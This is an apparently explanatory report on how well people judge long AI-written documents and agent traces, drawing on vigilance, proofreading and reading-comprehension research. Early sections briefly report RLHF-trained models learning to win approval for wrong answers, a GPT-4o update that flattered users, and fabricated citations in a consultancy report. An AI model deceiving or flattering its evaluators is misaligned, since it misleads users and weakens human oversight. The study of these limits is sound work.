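# Human Evaluation of Long Documents and Multi-Step Work

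## What it takes to judge a long piece of work

In human evaluation, people judge what an AI system has produced. An evaluator reads an output, such as a summary or a computer program, and may mark it correct or incorrect, score it out of five, or compare it with another version and choose the better one. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-technology research from 2023 to 2025, reports that the field still treats these judgments as the gold standard for long texts, where automatic scores work poorly.

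A person can judge a short answer in a minute. But AI systems now write research reports, rewrite large programs and carry out tasks with hundreds of steps. A person may need hours to read one such work product (the finished work being judged) and its source (the material it must be faithful to). How much a mistaken verdict matters depends on how people use it.

### What the verdicts are for

Many models learn from human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), evaluators compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict which output people will prefer, and the developer trains the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes RLHF as the main way of fine-tuning AI models, and as limited by human error and bias. Developers rely on people because they have no formula for the quality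 they want. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) points out that a computer can keep score in a video game, but that for many useful tasks only a person can supply an accurate training signal.

Training tolerates a fair number of wrong verdicts. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) deliberately corrupted the preference data for small reward models, and had to corrupt between a sixth and a third of the labels before the reward signal halved. A developer might not notice the damage, because the result of the standard check, which counts how often the reward model picks the preferred output of a pair, hardly changed. With half the labels corrupted, choosing outputs by their reward score worked no better than choosing at random, even though the scores kept rising.

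Mistakes that evaluators make consistently are worse than random ones, because a model can learn to exploit them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that RLHF taught small models of that period to win approval for wrong answers more often but barely made them more accurate. A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model flatter its users and feed their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly attributes this to a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. Trials with a small number of users missed the problem, even though a chat reply takes only seconds to read. Because those trials had gone well, OpenAI launched the update despite the misgivings of some expert testers, and began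 withdrawing it three days later.

People also use verdicts to decide which system is better. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test that OpenAI built from real professional work, experts ranked unlabelled work products, some by people and some by AI models. The tasks would take a professional seven hours on average and came with up to 17 reference files. A comparison took over an hour. Over hundreds of comparisons, random errors largely cancel out, but a bias that all the experts share does not. Claude Opus 4.1, the top model in the test, stood out for formatting and layout, and GPT-5 for accuracy. An expert can see a slide's layout at a glance but has to redo a calculation to check it, so hurried judging would presumably favour the better-looking work.

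Errors in these comparisons affect more than the ranking, because developers also use the human verdicts to test automatic graders. OpenAI's grader matched the experts' verdicts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. A grader that copied the experts' mistakes would score well on this test.

The third use is approval, where someone decides whether a particular piece of work may go out or a particular action may go ahead. Each decision concerns a single case, so errors don't average out. In 2025 the Australian government published a 237-page report by the consulting firm Deloitte that cited academic papers that do not exist and quoted words that a federal judge never wrote. According to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, Sydney University researcher Chris Rudge noticed the problem when he saw a book he had never heard of credited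 to a colleague, on a subject outside her field. Deloitte agreed to a partial refund, and the corrected version disclosed the use of a generative AI system. HealthDay (2026) reported a costlier case in the United States. A judge blocked new federal grant rules because health officials had defended them with studies that appear not to exist, but local teen pregnancy prevention programmes had already lost tens of millions of dollars in grants. AI is only suspected as the source of those studies.

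### Four kinds of length

A work product can itself be long, like the Deloitte report. The evaluator then has to read all of it, as well as the sources it relies on, because a footnote can look correct even if the paper it cites doesn't exist.

A short text can take just as much work to judge when its source is long. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) studied AI summaries of new novels. The summaries averaged about 600 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the novels about 121,000. One summary had a mother confronting the woman who had sold her daughter's manuscript. The evaluator rejected this because the confrontation never happens, which only someone who knew the whole book could tell. Kim and colleagues considered it infeasible to pay people to read long books only to judge summaries, so they hired people who had already read them for pleasure. Wu and colleagues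 (2021) had estimated that collecting data from people who read the entire book would cost over 50 times as much per judgment as their own method, which broke the book into sections.

In a large collection, each item may be short, but there are thousands of them. Mei and colleagues faced this problem when they searched 9,172 conference papers for their survey, looking for those that both studied the generation of long texts and used human evaluation. To be certain of finding them all, someone would have had to look at every paper, even those that seemed irrelevant. Instead, they used keyword searches and a vote among three language models to narrow the set to 1,891, then checked parts of the result by hand.

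Work can also be long because it has many steps that depend on each other. An AI agent, a system that acts as well as writes, might search files, edit some, run a program and react to the result. Its trace is the record of its actions, observations and explanations. The evaluator has to read the trace in order and remember earlier steps. For example, deleting a folder at step 60 is harmless if the agent copied its contents at step 12, but the files are lost if that copy failed and nobody noticed.

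Real jobs combine these. An agent that writes a literature review searches a large collection, summarizes long papers in a sentence each, and delivers a long document. The trace of its work may be even longer.

### Errors, and finding them

Faithfulness means that the source supports what a text says. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) uses a strict definition from earlier work, which counts a statement as an error if it contradicts the source or if the source doesn't state, heavily imply or logically entail it. So a true statement can be unfaithful if the writer brought it in from elsewhere, and a faithful summary of a mistaken article will repeat the article's mistakes.

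An omission is something important in the source or the task that the work leaves out. Kim and colleagues found that readers of the novels often complained of omissions. These are hard to catch because an evaluator who checks each line of a summary against the source can approve every line even if the summary leaves out the ending.

A holistic judgment is one score or preference for the whole work product. This is the usual practice. Krishna and colleagues found 44 papers that used human evaluation of long summaries, and in 37 of them evaluators judged the full summary at once. The alternative is to judge small pieces called content units, such as clauses or single claims, and add up the results.

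An evaluator's detection rate is the share of the errors present that he or she finds. Measuring it requires knowing where the errors are, and the easiest way to know is to plant them. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. This rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. So the company also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request had been swapped for a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 of them refused it, a detection rate of 13.6%. The company was arguing for replacing this kind of review with an automatic check, and the testers had no code of their own at risk. Owners of a real project might do better, but they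 would have to do much better to catch most dangerous commands.

An evaluator can easily get a high detection rate by objecting to everything, but this produces false alarms, which are correct passages or steps marked as wrong. Wen and colleagues treat approval as the positive verdict, so they use "false positive" for a wrong answer that people accept, which is a missed error rather than a false alarm.

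Researchers usually describe searches of large collections in terms of recall, the share of relevant items that the search found, and precision, the share of selected items that are relevant. When Mei and colleagues examined 356 of the papers that their filters had kept, 72 turned out not to belong, so precision was about 80%. Recall is harder to measure because the missing papers are among the rejected ones, which nobody has read. They drew 50 papers from part of the rejected set and found 3 that the filters should have kept. They report this as a false negative rate of around 6%, but it is a share of the rejected papers, while recall is a share of the relevant ones. If the relevant items are errors, recall is the same as the detection rate, and false alarms lower precision.

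### Agreement and accuracy

Usually nobody has planted the errors and there is no answer key. Researchers can still give the same work to several evaluators and measure agreement, which is how often they independently reach the same verdict. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) uses a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians, A and C, sort 20 charts of babies' heart rates before birth into normal and abnormal.

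| | C: abnormal | C: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: abnormal** | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| **A: normal** | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| **Total** | 9 | 11 | 20 |

They agree on 6 + 11 = 17 charts out of 20, or 0.85. Some of that would happen even if neither looked at the charts. A says "abnormal" 30% of the time and C 45%, so two people handing out labels at random at those rates would both say "abnormal" on 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135 of the charts and both say "normal" on 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.385. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.52. Kappa measures how much of the remaining room the doctors' agreement fills:

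kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. (This is Cohen's version; two other common definitions of chance give 0.68 and 0.70 here.) The correction matters most when one verdict is rare. If nearly all the charts are normal, the doctors will agree on most of them even if they disagree on the few abnormal ones, so the plain percentage will be high. Errors in a decent report are similarly rare, so the correction matters there too.

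Kappa doesn't measure whether the doctors are right. If both misread the same chart in the same way, that counts as agreement. Accuracy is how often verdicts match the best available account of the truth, and it can differ considerably from agreement. Wen and colleagues asked students with programming experience to judge whether AI-written programs were correct, with ten minutes for each. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the students' verdicts correlated 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with the programs' actual correctness. A pilot study suggests this happened because the students relied on a few simple tests of their own, 2.4 per program on average, and a program with a subtle fault can pass everyone's simple tests.

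Those programs had an answer key, a set of tests averaging 34 per problem. For the reading-comprehension questions in the same study, the key came from three to five people who had answered without a time limit. For long work, the best available key is often another human judgment made with more time. The GDPval experts' 71% measures agreement, and without an answer key, how often they were right is unknown.

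Many studies do not even report how much their evaluators agreed. Of the papers Mei and colleagues read that had more than one evaluator, only 51% gave an agreement figure. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most of the methods sections also lacked an agreement figure.

### A report with 400 claims

Suppose an AI system writes a 40-page report containing 400 checkable claims, such as dates, quantities, quotations and study findings. Eight of the claims are wrong, but the evaluator does not know whether the report contains any errors.

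An ideal evaluator would read every page and identify all 400 claims, including those in subordinate clauses and chart labels. For each one, she would check that the cited source exists, find the relevant passage, and confirm that it supports the claim. She would give claim 390 the same care as claim 10. She would mark the eight wrong claims and raise no false alarms among the others. After finding five errors, she would keep checking just as carefully, because she would not know how many were left. She would also remember page 3 well enough to notice if page 38 contradicted it.

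Then she would put the report aside and go back to the request and the sources to work out what a good report should contain and whether this one does.

She would also have to decide how much the eight errors matter, since one might be a misspelled name and another the number that the main recommendation depends on. Deloitte maintained that its corrections did not change the report's findings or recommendations. To test a statement like that, an evaluator has to trace which conclusions depend on which claims, and a list of wrong footnotes does not include that information.

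## How attention lapses during long checking tasks

Ideally, an evaluator would check claim 390 of a 400-claim report as carefully as claim 10. But people who watch for rare events usually can't sustain that care, and many begin to miss more of them within half an hour. Psychologists call this decline in detection over time the vigilance decrement. They have studied it for more than 75 years, mostly with lights, tones and clock hands rather than pages of prose.

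### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen searched the Bay of Biscay by radar for German submarines. The longer they watched, the more blips they missed, although they were thoroughly trained and highly motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. Shalev describes the test Mackworth designed in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white face, one step per second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, so about one movement in a hundred was a target, and the observer had to report each skip.

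Mackworth had some observers watch for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a book from the US National Academies, reports that detection fell by about 10 percent after the first half hour and then more gradually. Observers who took the break recovered completely. Mackworth also had some observers wait for a telephone call while they watched. The call came after an hour, with a message to try harder, and their detection rose sharply. Shalev attributes the improvement to the motivating message, but Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, attribute it to the interruption and report that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

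Many later experiments found the same early drop. *Predicting Human Performance III* (Teichner, 1972) compared 37 studies of simple visual signals. When the signal was stationary, detection declined slightly, and nearly all of the decline came within about 35 minutes. Detection declined more when signals moved or changed, which Teichner attributed partly to tired eyes. He thought the studies were poor because few gave people enough practice or measured how well they could detect the signal before the watch began.

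### Not seeing an error and not reporting it

An observer who reports fewer targets may be noticing fewer, or may have become more reluctant to report a doubtful one. Signal detection theory separates the two, as *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains. Each event gives the observer some amount of evidence that it is a target. Targets give more evidence on average, but their range overlaps with that of other events, so the observer reports a target only when the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the difference between the average evidence from targets and from other events, measured in standard deviations.

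Researchers calculate sensitivity and the criterion, c, from the detection rate H and the false alarm rate F. The function z converts a proportion to a position on the normal curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher c means a more cautious observer. Take an evaluator who at first marks 80% of the wrong claims in a report and 10% of the correct ones, and who later marks only 66% of the wrong ones. The false alarms show which kind of change has happened:

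| | Wrong claims marked | Correct claims marked | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Later, if only more cautious | 66% | 4% | 2.12 | 0.64 |
| Later, if only less sensitive | 66% | 19% | 1.28 | 0.22 |

A checker who has become too cautious about marking claims can catch the errors they have started to miss by marking more of the doubtful ones. If the checker has instead lost sensitivity, doing this will raise far more false alarms for each extra error found.

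Psychologists have argued since 1963 about which change causes the decrement. That year, one pair of researchers found that people's criterion became more cautious, and another pair found that their sensitivity fell. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues seemed to favour sensitivity, which declined in the vast majority of the 138 experimental conditions it covered.

But many of these tasks were so easy that people raised almost no false alarms. A false alarm rate that starts near zero has almost no room to fall, so when people become more cautious, only their detections drop, and the formula gives a lower sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues showed this by having people watch a stream of words for four-legged animals. Some of the other words named animals without four legs, which are easier to mistake for targets. Sensitivity appeared to fall across all the words, but when the researchers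 compared the targets with only these confusable words, they found that people had become more cautious and no less sensitive. Klein and Feltmate accept that floor effects can make sensitivity appear to fall, but think it goes too far to conclude that real losses never happen.

Observers can also stop attending for a while. A newer method detects these lapses by varying the strength of the signal, since a person who isn't attending will miss even obvious signals. McCarley and Yamani used it in 2021 and found more caution, more lapses and some loss of sensitivity as the task went on. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that later studies using the same method found only the first two. A 2026 paper by McCarley and others also found no change in sensitivity. On balance, recent evidence therefore favours caution and lapses as the explanation.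 Lapses may be the harder problem for an evaluator, because instructions to mark anything doubtful don't help a reader who has gone through half a page without taking it in.

### Why attention fades

The most widely held explanation, depletion, is that attention draws on a limited supply, which continuous monitoring uses up and only rest restores. Its supporters point out that people rate these dull tasks as hard work. The opposite explanation, underload, is that the task is too monotonous to hold attention, so the mind wanders.

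Resource-control theory combines the two. It holds that the mind wanders by default and that people must make an effort to control it. The supply of attention stays constant, but control weakens over time, so more attention goes to unrelated thoughts. Opportunity-cost theory is similar, but it holds that attention shifts because people judge other things to think about as more attractive by comparison as a task goes on.

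Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, explain that most depletion theories predict lower sensitivity to the target, while resource control theory predicts breaks in focus. They had students watch 1,200 pairs of letters, including 40 targets, for 40 minutes. Half the students had to compare each pair with a pattern held in memory, which should have drained them faster. Their performance did fall more steeply, but only when the researchers counted slow responses as misses. Eye tracking showed that students took increasingly long to look from one letter to the other and to respond. This looks more like interrupted attention than a lost ability to recognize the target.

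Curley, Rhodes and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination*, also compared tasks with and without a memory load. Accuracy fell from 91% in the first quarter to 89% afterwards, with no significant difference between the tasks. This is slight evidence against depletion, though with a drop of only two points, a difference between the tasks would be hard to detect.

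Money provides another test, because a reward shouldn't restore a supply that has run out. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (Esterman, Grosso and colleagues, 2016) cites an experiment in which people's performance fell over two hours and recovered once they were offered an incentive. In the paper's own ten-minute test, people started with $18 and pressed a key for photographs of cities, but not for occasional ones of mountains. In one version, they lost 25 cents each time they pressed for a mountain, and performance declined as usual. In the other, they would lose the whole $18 if they pressed for one specially marked mountain, which they believed could appear at any moment. Their performance declined less, particularly if they had already done the first version. This fits the opportunity-cost account, since the amount at stake stayed the same until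 the marked mountain appeared.

The most direct test of resource-control theory used data from 617 people who did a 33-minute computer task. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (Luna, Tortajada and colleagues, 2022) measured control by how much distracting arrows interfered with people's responses to a central arrow. Control and vigilance declined together, as the theory predicts. But the two declines were weakly correlated, and the measure of each person's decline in control was unreliable. Two earlier studies by other groups had found evidence against the theory.

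Some experiments support more than one explanation for lapses in attention. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) had people watch for targets during a driving task, and needed overload, underload and opportunity cost to explain the results.

*Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, September 2026), an editorial introducing a collection of new papers, concluded that no single theory accounts for the decrement. In two of the papers, greater motivation and interest reduced both mind wandering and the decline in performance. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek take this as evidence against depleted capacity as the cause. Lupiáñez and Luna had both worked on the resource-control test, but they don't claim that their theory has prevailed over the others. All three expect the explanation to combine control, motivation,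 mind wandering and people's working surroundings.

### When errors are rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. In a 1969 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report any row with one slightly larger disc. Between 2% and 36% of rows had one. When these rows were more common, people detected a larger share of them but also raised more false alarms. People who expect few targets need stronger evidence before they report one.

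This can be a sensible policy for someone who wants as many correct verdicts as possible. If p is the share of claims that are wrong, the best criterion is:

c = ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′

An evaluator with a d′ of 2 who follows this rule detects 76% of the errors when 36% of the claims are wrong, but only 17% when 2% are wrong. In the 400-claim report, that 17% is one or two of the eight errors. More than 98% of the evaluator's verdicts on the report are still correct, but approving every claim without reading it would get 98% right.

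The best criterion changes if missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm. If a miss is 49 times as bad, the best criterion detects 84% of the errors and produces about 62 false alarms among the 392 correct claims. Evaluators who are told only to give accurate verdicts have to guess this ratio.

Nobody does this calculation while reading, but people do seem to adjust to the rate they experience. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies supporting the idea that observers expect too many targets at first, then reduce their reports towards the true rate. This would explain part of the vigilance decrement without tiredness. It would also mean that an evaluator who has just checked 50 correct claims needs more convincing that the next one is wrong.

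Past experience can also help. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several experiments in which people who had trained with frequent targets did better later, even when targets became rare. Evaluators might benefit from practising on reports full of planted errors, though the effect may not last through a long document.

Rarity may also help explain why so few of Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command, since each session contained only one. The company would have had to vary that number to test this.

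### What proofreaders miss

Proofreading experiments come closer to the work of checking a report. Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, gave 48 people passages of about 350 words, each containing 24 errors. The spelling errors mostly produced non-words, such as "broght". The grammar errors included wrong verb forms, such as "plaster" for "plasters", and mistakes in punctuation and capitalization. The meaning errors were correctly spelled but wrong words, such as "moon" for "sun", or "smokers" and "nonsmokers" swapped.

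| Type of error | Found and corrected |
|---|---|
| Spelling | 76% |
| Grammar | 63% |
| Meaning | 39% |

Some of these failures came from not knowing the correction. Overall, people corrected 59% of the errors when they had to find them themselves and 83% when Shafto marked them in bold italics, so more than half of the failures came from not noticing the error.

A reader can catch a misspelling like "broght" by looking at one word, but has to understand the sentence to notice that "moon" should be "sun". Most errors in a research report take this kind of understanding to catch. AI systems rarely misspell words, but a wrong date or a reversed finding looks just like a correct one.

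The conditions also made the task easier. People had seven minutes per passage, or 50 words a minute. At that pace, a 40-page report with 500 words to a page would take six hours and 40 minutes. The readers knew that there were errors to find, and the passages had about one every 15 words. An evaluator who reads faster and expects a sound report would probably do worse than 39% on errors of meaning.

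Even misspellings can be hard to see if they look or sound right. In *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, a study of Danish text, readers noticed about a third of the misspellings across the four types tested. They noticed 21% of words with a missing double consonant and 43% of words with a missing syllable. Most of the misspellings sounded like the correct word.

Familiarity with a text might help readers find errors by freeing their attention for the details, or hinder them because they see what they expect. *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior* describes one study in which people who had already read a passage proofread it faster and more accurately, and another in which familiarity made them miss more errors. The results may differ because the first study used whole essays and the second used separate sentences. In further experiments,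 people noticed more misspellings in a passage if they had typed it out, but not if they had used its information to write their own essay. Evaluators therefore can't count on checking a second draft better because they have read the first, and helping to write the first may not give them an advantage either.

### From clock hands to prose

Shalev compares Mackworth's task to reviewing a long text for spelling mistakes, but only as an illustration. Shafto's passages took at most seven minutes each, too short to show how detection changes by the third hour. Code review allows a more direct test of whether position affects detection, because researchers can compare the files at the top of a long change with those further down.

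Performance may decline less in reading, because a report varies more than a clock face and some complex monitoring tasks show little or no decrement. Adams and colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours. Their performance hardly fell, although they missed many signals throughout. By contrast, Jerison's observers watched three displays, and their performance declined from the first signal onward. *Vigilance and Target Detection* calls these results perplexing.

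One possible explanation is the kind of thinking each task requires. Fisk and Schneider found that performance declined only on tasks that still needed deliberate effort, and not on a detection task that people had practised over several hundred trials until it became automatic. Spotting a non-word is nearly automatic for a fluent reader, but checking whether a study supports the sentence that cites it takes effort every time, so performance on that check should be more likely to decline. If so, an evaluator could feel alert and keep catching typing errors late in a report while missing more of the unsupported claims, which matter more.

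The size and timing of the decline are the findings least certain to apply to reading. Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish vigilance, which is watching for infrequent changes, from sustained attention, which is continuously processing a richer stream of information. Reading seems closer to sustained attention. Shalev considers it an open question whether declines over minutes and over an hour are the same phenomenon. Mackworth's half hour is therefore weak grounds for setting a limit on reading sessions.

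The low-prevalence effect is more likely to apply to reading, because it depends on expectations, which readers also have. The distinction between caution and sensitivity is also more likely to carry over, because it works for any task with detections and false alarms, but its assumptions are harder to meet when the task is checking prose. Mackworth's observers knew exactly what a skip looked like, while an evaluator may not know what kinds of error a report contains.

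### Pacing, rewards and breaks

Readers' biggest advantage over participants in monitoring experiments is that they can slow down, stop or go back. Participants detect fewer targets when events come faster, even if the share of targets stays the same. They also do worse when events come at irregular intervals, because they can't rest in between. A daily quota of reports takes away much of a reader's freedom to set the pace. Gartenberg and colleagues' result suggests that people who have only become slower may begin to miss things once they have a deadline.

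Rewards help in a more limited way. In Esterman and colleagues' earlier work, paying people for performance raised their accuracy throughout the task, but it still declined just as steeply. Only the threat of one large loss reduced the decline. Similarly, an evaluator might stay more alert when looking for one serious error that could be anywhere in the report than when earning a small payment for each error, but a ten-minute task with photographs is weak evidence about a day of reading.

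Feedback has a larger measured effect. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, sensitivity fell during an 18-minute monitoring task by 1.09 standardized units without feedback and by 0.40 with it. The experimenters could give feedback because they knew which events were targets, but someone managing evaluators knows only about errors that were planted or already confirmed.

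Breaks are the remedy that has been studied longest. Besides Mackworth's half-hour rest, Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Short breaks add little time, but long ones add up. At three minutes per claim, the 400-claim report takes 20 hours to check, or 40 half-hour sessions, and half-hour breaks between them would nearly double the total. A reader who comes back to page 38 after a rest may also no longer remember page 3, a problem Mackworth's clock-watchers didn't have because they could spot each skip without remembering earlier ones.

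## What readers remember, miss and skip in long texts

An evaluator who reaches page 35 of a report can't keep the previous 34 pages in mind. She relies on what psychologists call a situation model, a mental picture of what the text describes, such as who did what, when and why. She adds to this model as she reads and soon forgets most of the wording. Only a small part of the model is active at any moment, usually the part the last few sentences were about. The rest stays in long-term memory until something brings it back. Readers need to update the model when new information conflicts with it, but they often fail to (Richter and Singer, 2017).

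### How readers notice a conflict

Readers check new sentences against what they already know, even when they don't intend to. *Validation in Reading Comprehension* describes this checking as immediate and routine, but it depends on retrieving the right memory. Weil and Mudrik (2020) summarize one account with three overlapping processes: the words of a new sentence automatically reactivate related material in memory (resonance), the reader links the sentence to that material (integration), and the reader tests whether the two fit (validation).

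Suppose a clinic's patient count for 2024 is given as 1,200 on page 3 of a report and 2,100 on page 35. If the two figures were in neighbouring sentences, the evaluator would still have the first in mind when she read the second. On page 35, the mention of the clinic has to remind her of a sentence from 32 pages earlier, and it may instead remind her of something else about the clinic, such as its staffing, which doesn't conflict with the new figure. Even if she remembers both figures, she may not compare them. *What Causes Children's Failures to Detect Inconsistencies in Text* treats this failure to compare as a separate problem from failing to hold both statements in memory.

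Some contradictions slow readers down even when several sentences separate the conflicting details. In 1993, Albrecht and O'Brien had people read a story in which Mary, a strict vegetarian, orders a cheeseburger several sentences after readers learn about her diet. People read that line more slowly than when Mary had been described as liking junk food. But the separation was much shorter than 32 pages, and Mary's diet was the most memorable thing about her.

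Readers can also slow down without noticing an inconsistency. In one experiment in *Text validation*, people had to say whether sentences were consistent with the text before them, and they missed almost half of the inconsistencies. In another, the researchers turned the same sentences into questions. People then did about as well on the inconsistent items as on the consistent ones, so those in the first experiment had probably remembered the relevant facts but not used them. An evaluator might therefore do better with a specific question, such as how many patients the clinic treated in 2024, than with an instruction to look for contradictions, provided someone knows which questions to ask.

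### The illusion of knowing

People can miss a contradiction even between neighbouring sentences. *The illusion of knowing* (Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein, 1982) gave 94 students three short texts each and told them to search for contradictions. They practised on an example first, and they could take their time and reread. In two of the three texts, the last sentence contradicted the one before it. One text mentioned erratic changes in voters' opinions and then explained why those opinions were stable.

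Half the students read single paragraphs, and the other half read the same paragraphs after two introductory ones. The researchers also varied the wording of the final sentences. Some referred back to the point they contradicted ("this stability"), while others presented the contradiction as a new conclusion ("thus stabilizing political opinions").

| Wording of the contradiction | Found in one-paragraph texts | Found in three-paragraph texts |
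|---|---|---|
| Refers back to the earlier point | 42 of 47 (89%) | 30 of 47 (64%) |
| Presented as new | 32 of 47 (68%) | 18 of 47 (38%) |

Adding two introductory paragraphs lowered overall detection of contradictions from 79% to 51%, although the contradictory sentences were still next to each other. Greater caution doesn't explain the drop, because students with the longer texts also wrongly flagged the last two sentences of consistent texts slightly more often (19% compared with 15%). Sensitivity (d′) fell from about 1.8 to 0.9.

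Glenberg and colleagues think that readers try to connect each new sentence to something they have already read. A longer text gives them more to connect it to, including passages that don't conflict with it. A phrase like "this stability" makes readers look for the stability it refers to, but they can accept a new conclusion without looking back. Students missed contradictions more often when they were phrased as new information. Most claims in a research report are phrased this way, and a conflicting figure on page 35 usually would be too.

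Students also rated how well they had understood each text, from 1 to 4. They gave a 3 or 4 in 45 of the 66 cases (68%) where they had missed the contradiction, and in 97 of the 122 (80%) where they had found it. An evaluator's feeling that she has understood a report is therefore weak evidence that it contains no contradictions. Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers assume they understand until they hit a problem, such as an unfamiliar term. A contradiction they haven't noticed gives them no reason to doubt their understanding. According to the National Academies' *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994), people can be as ready to act on an illusion of understanding as on real understanding.

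Cases where students missed a contradiction but felt confident were spread across the group about as chance would predict, rather than concentrated among a few careless students, so dismissing the worst evaluators might not help much.

The researchers had earlier used a text closer to a long report. It was 1,600 words long, and a late sentence contradicted a point that readers had to infer from what came before. They didn't tell students to look for contradictions. In the second of two such studies, every student missed the contradiction, and 95% were confident that they had understood the passage. The distance between the conflicting points, the need for inference and the lack of a warning could each have contributed. But Glenberg and colleagues thought that introductory paragraphs might help readers who were preparing to write an essay, because those readers would try to organize the whole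 text in their minds. An evaluator who has to explain her verdict might read that way too.

Readers who miss a contradiction may also be unable to spot it later from memory. In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, Otero and Kintsch had people read and then recall brief paragraphs containing contradictory statements. Many people didn't notice the contradictions, and they often remembered only one of the two statements, remembered neither, or explained the conflict away. Otero and Kintsch attributed this to readers trusting too much in their overall interpretation of the text or in their prior beliefs. An evaluator who has decided by page 20 that the clinic is growing fast might take the figure of 2,100 as confirmation, or assume that the two figures cover different periods. Asking her at the end whether the report was consistent probably wouldn't uncover the error.

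### How people skim

In *Discrepancy detection and vulnerability to misleading postevent information* (1986), people who naturally read more slowly were more likely to notice a mismatch between a text and what they remembered. But evaluators often don't have time to read carefully, so they skim, reading quickly and skipping words, paragraphs or pages to get the gist. Skimming differs from searching, which means looking for something specified in advance, such as every mention of a particular clinic. In sampling, the evaluator picks passages by a fixed rule, ideally at random, and checks them carefully to estimate the quality of the rest. A skimmer instead decides what to read as she goes, so the parts she reads may not be typical.

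In *Text skimming*, Duggan and Payne (2009) tested whether skimming works. They gave 32 students two magazine articles of just over 3,000 words, on hypnosis and on attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, with a little over five minutes for each. Reading a whole article in that time would have required 600 words a minute, and normal speed is about 225. Each student skimmed one article and read only the first or second half of the other at normal speed. The students then judged from memory whether statements about each whole article were true or false.

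| Type of statement | d′ after skimming | d′ after reading half | False statements accepted after skimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important point | 1.67 | 1.13 | 28% |
| Minor point | 0.92 | 0.86 | 40% |
| Inference from the text | 1.38 | 1.21 | 31% |

Only the advantage on important points was statistically reliable. Skimmers knew no more about the minor points than people who had read half the article, and they accepted 40% of the false statements about them. They were also more inclined to answer "true" regardless of the statement, in this experiment and in one of the three later ones. A readiness to accept whatever sounds familiar would be a bad trait in an evaluator, although remembering an article is a different task from judging a report.

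Duggan and Payne think skimmers decide when to move on by satisficing, or settling for what is good enough. The reader keeps a rough sense of how quickly she is learning something useful. When that rate drops below a threshold, she jumps to the start of the next section, probably the next paragraph. The less time she has, the higher she sets the threshold.

Nobody has measured the threshold directly, but eye-tracking results from a second experiment were consistent with the idea. Skimmers spent more time on the first half of each paragraph than on the second, more on paragraphs near the top of the page, and more on early pages than on late ones. They also rarely turned back. In the first experiment, 31 of the 32 students went through the pages in order, and on average they went back to only one page.

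Skimmers may do well mainly because they cover the whole text, rather than because they can spot what matters. In the second experiment, skimming had no significant advantage over reading half of every paragraph, even on important points. However, *Skim reading by satisficing*, Duggan and Payne's later analysis of the eye-tracking data, found that skimmers directed their attention to the most important information and remembered the text better as a result. So they probably have some skill at choosing what to read, though an evaluator who read the first half of every paragraph might do almost as well.

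Layout also affects how well skimming works. When Duggan and Payne rearranged the articles as websites in which readers could move only up and down a menu, skimming lost its advantage. Adding links between related pages restored the advantage for important points. Evaluators may therefore find a work product harder to skim if it is scattered across many files.

Students in the first experiment also struggled to remember where they had read things. Given a sentence and a list of the 11 page headings, they picked the right page about 25% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing. An evaluator who suspects that page 35 conflicts with something earlier may have similar trouble finding the earlier passage, unless she remembers a word to search for.

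### Skimming the 400-claim report

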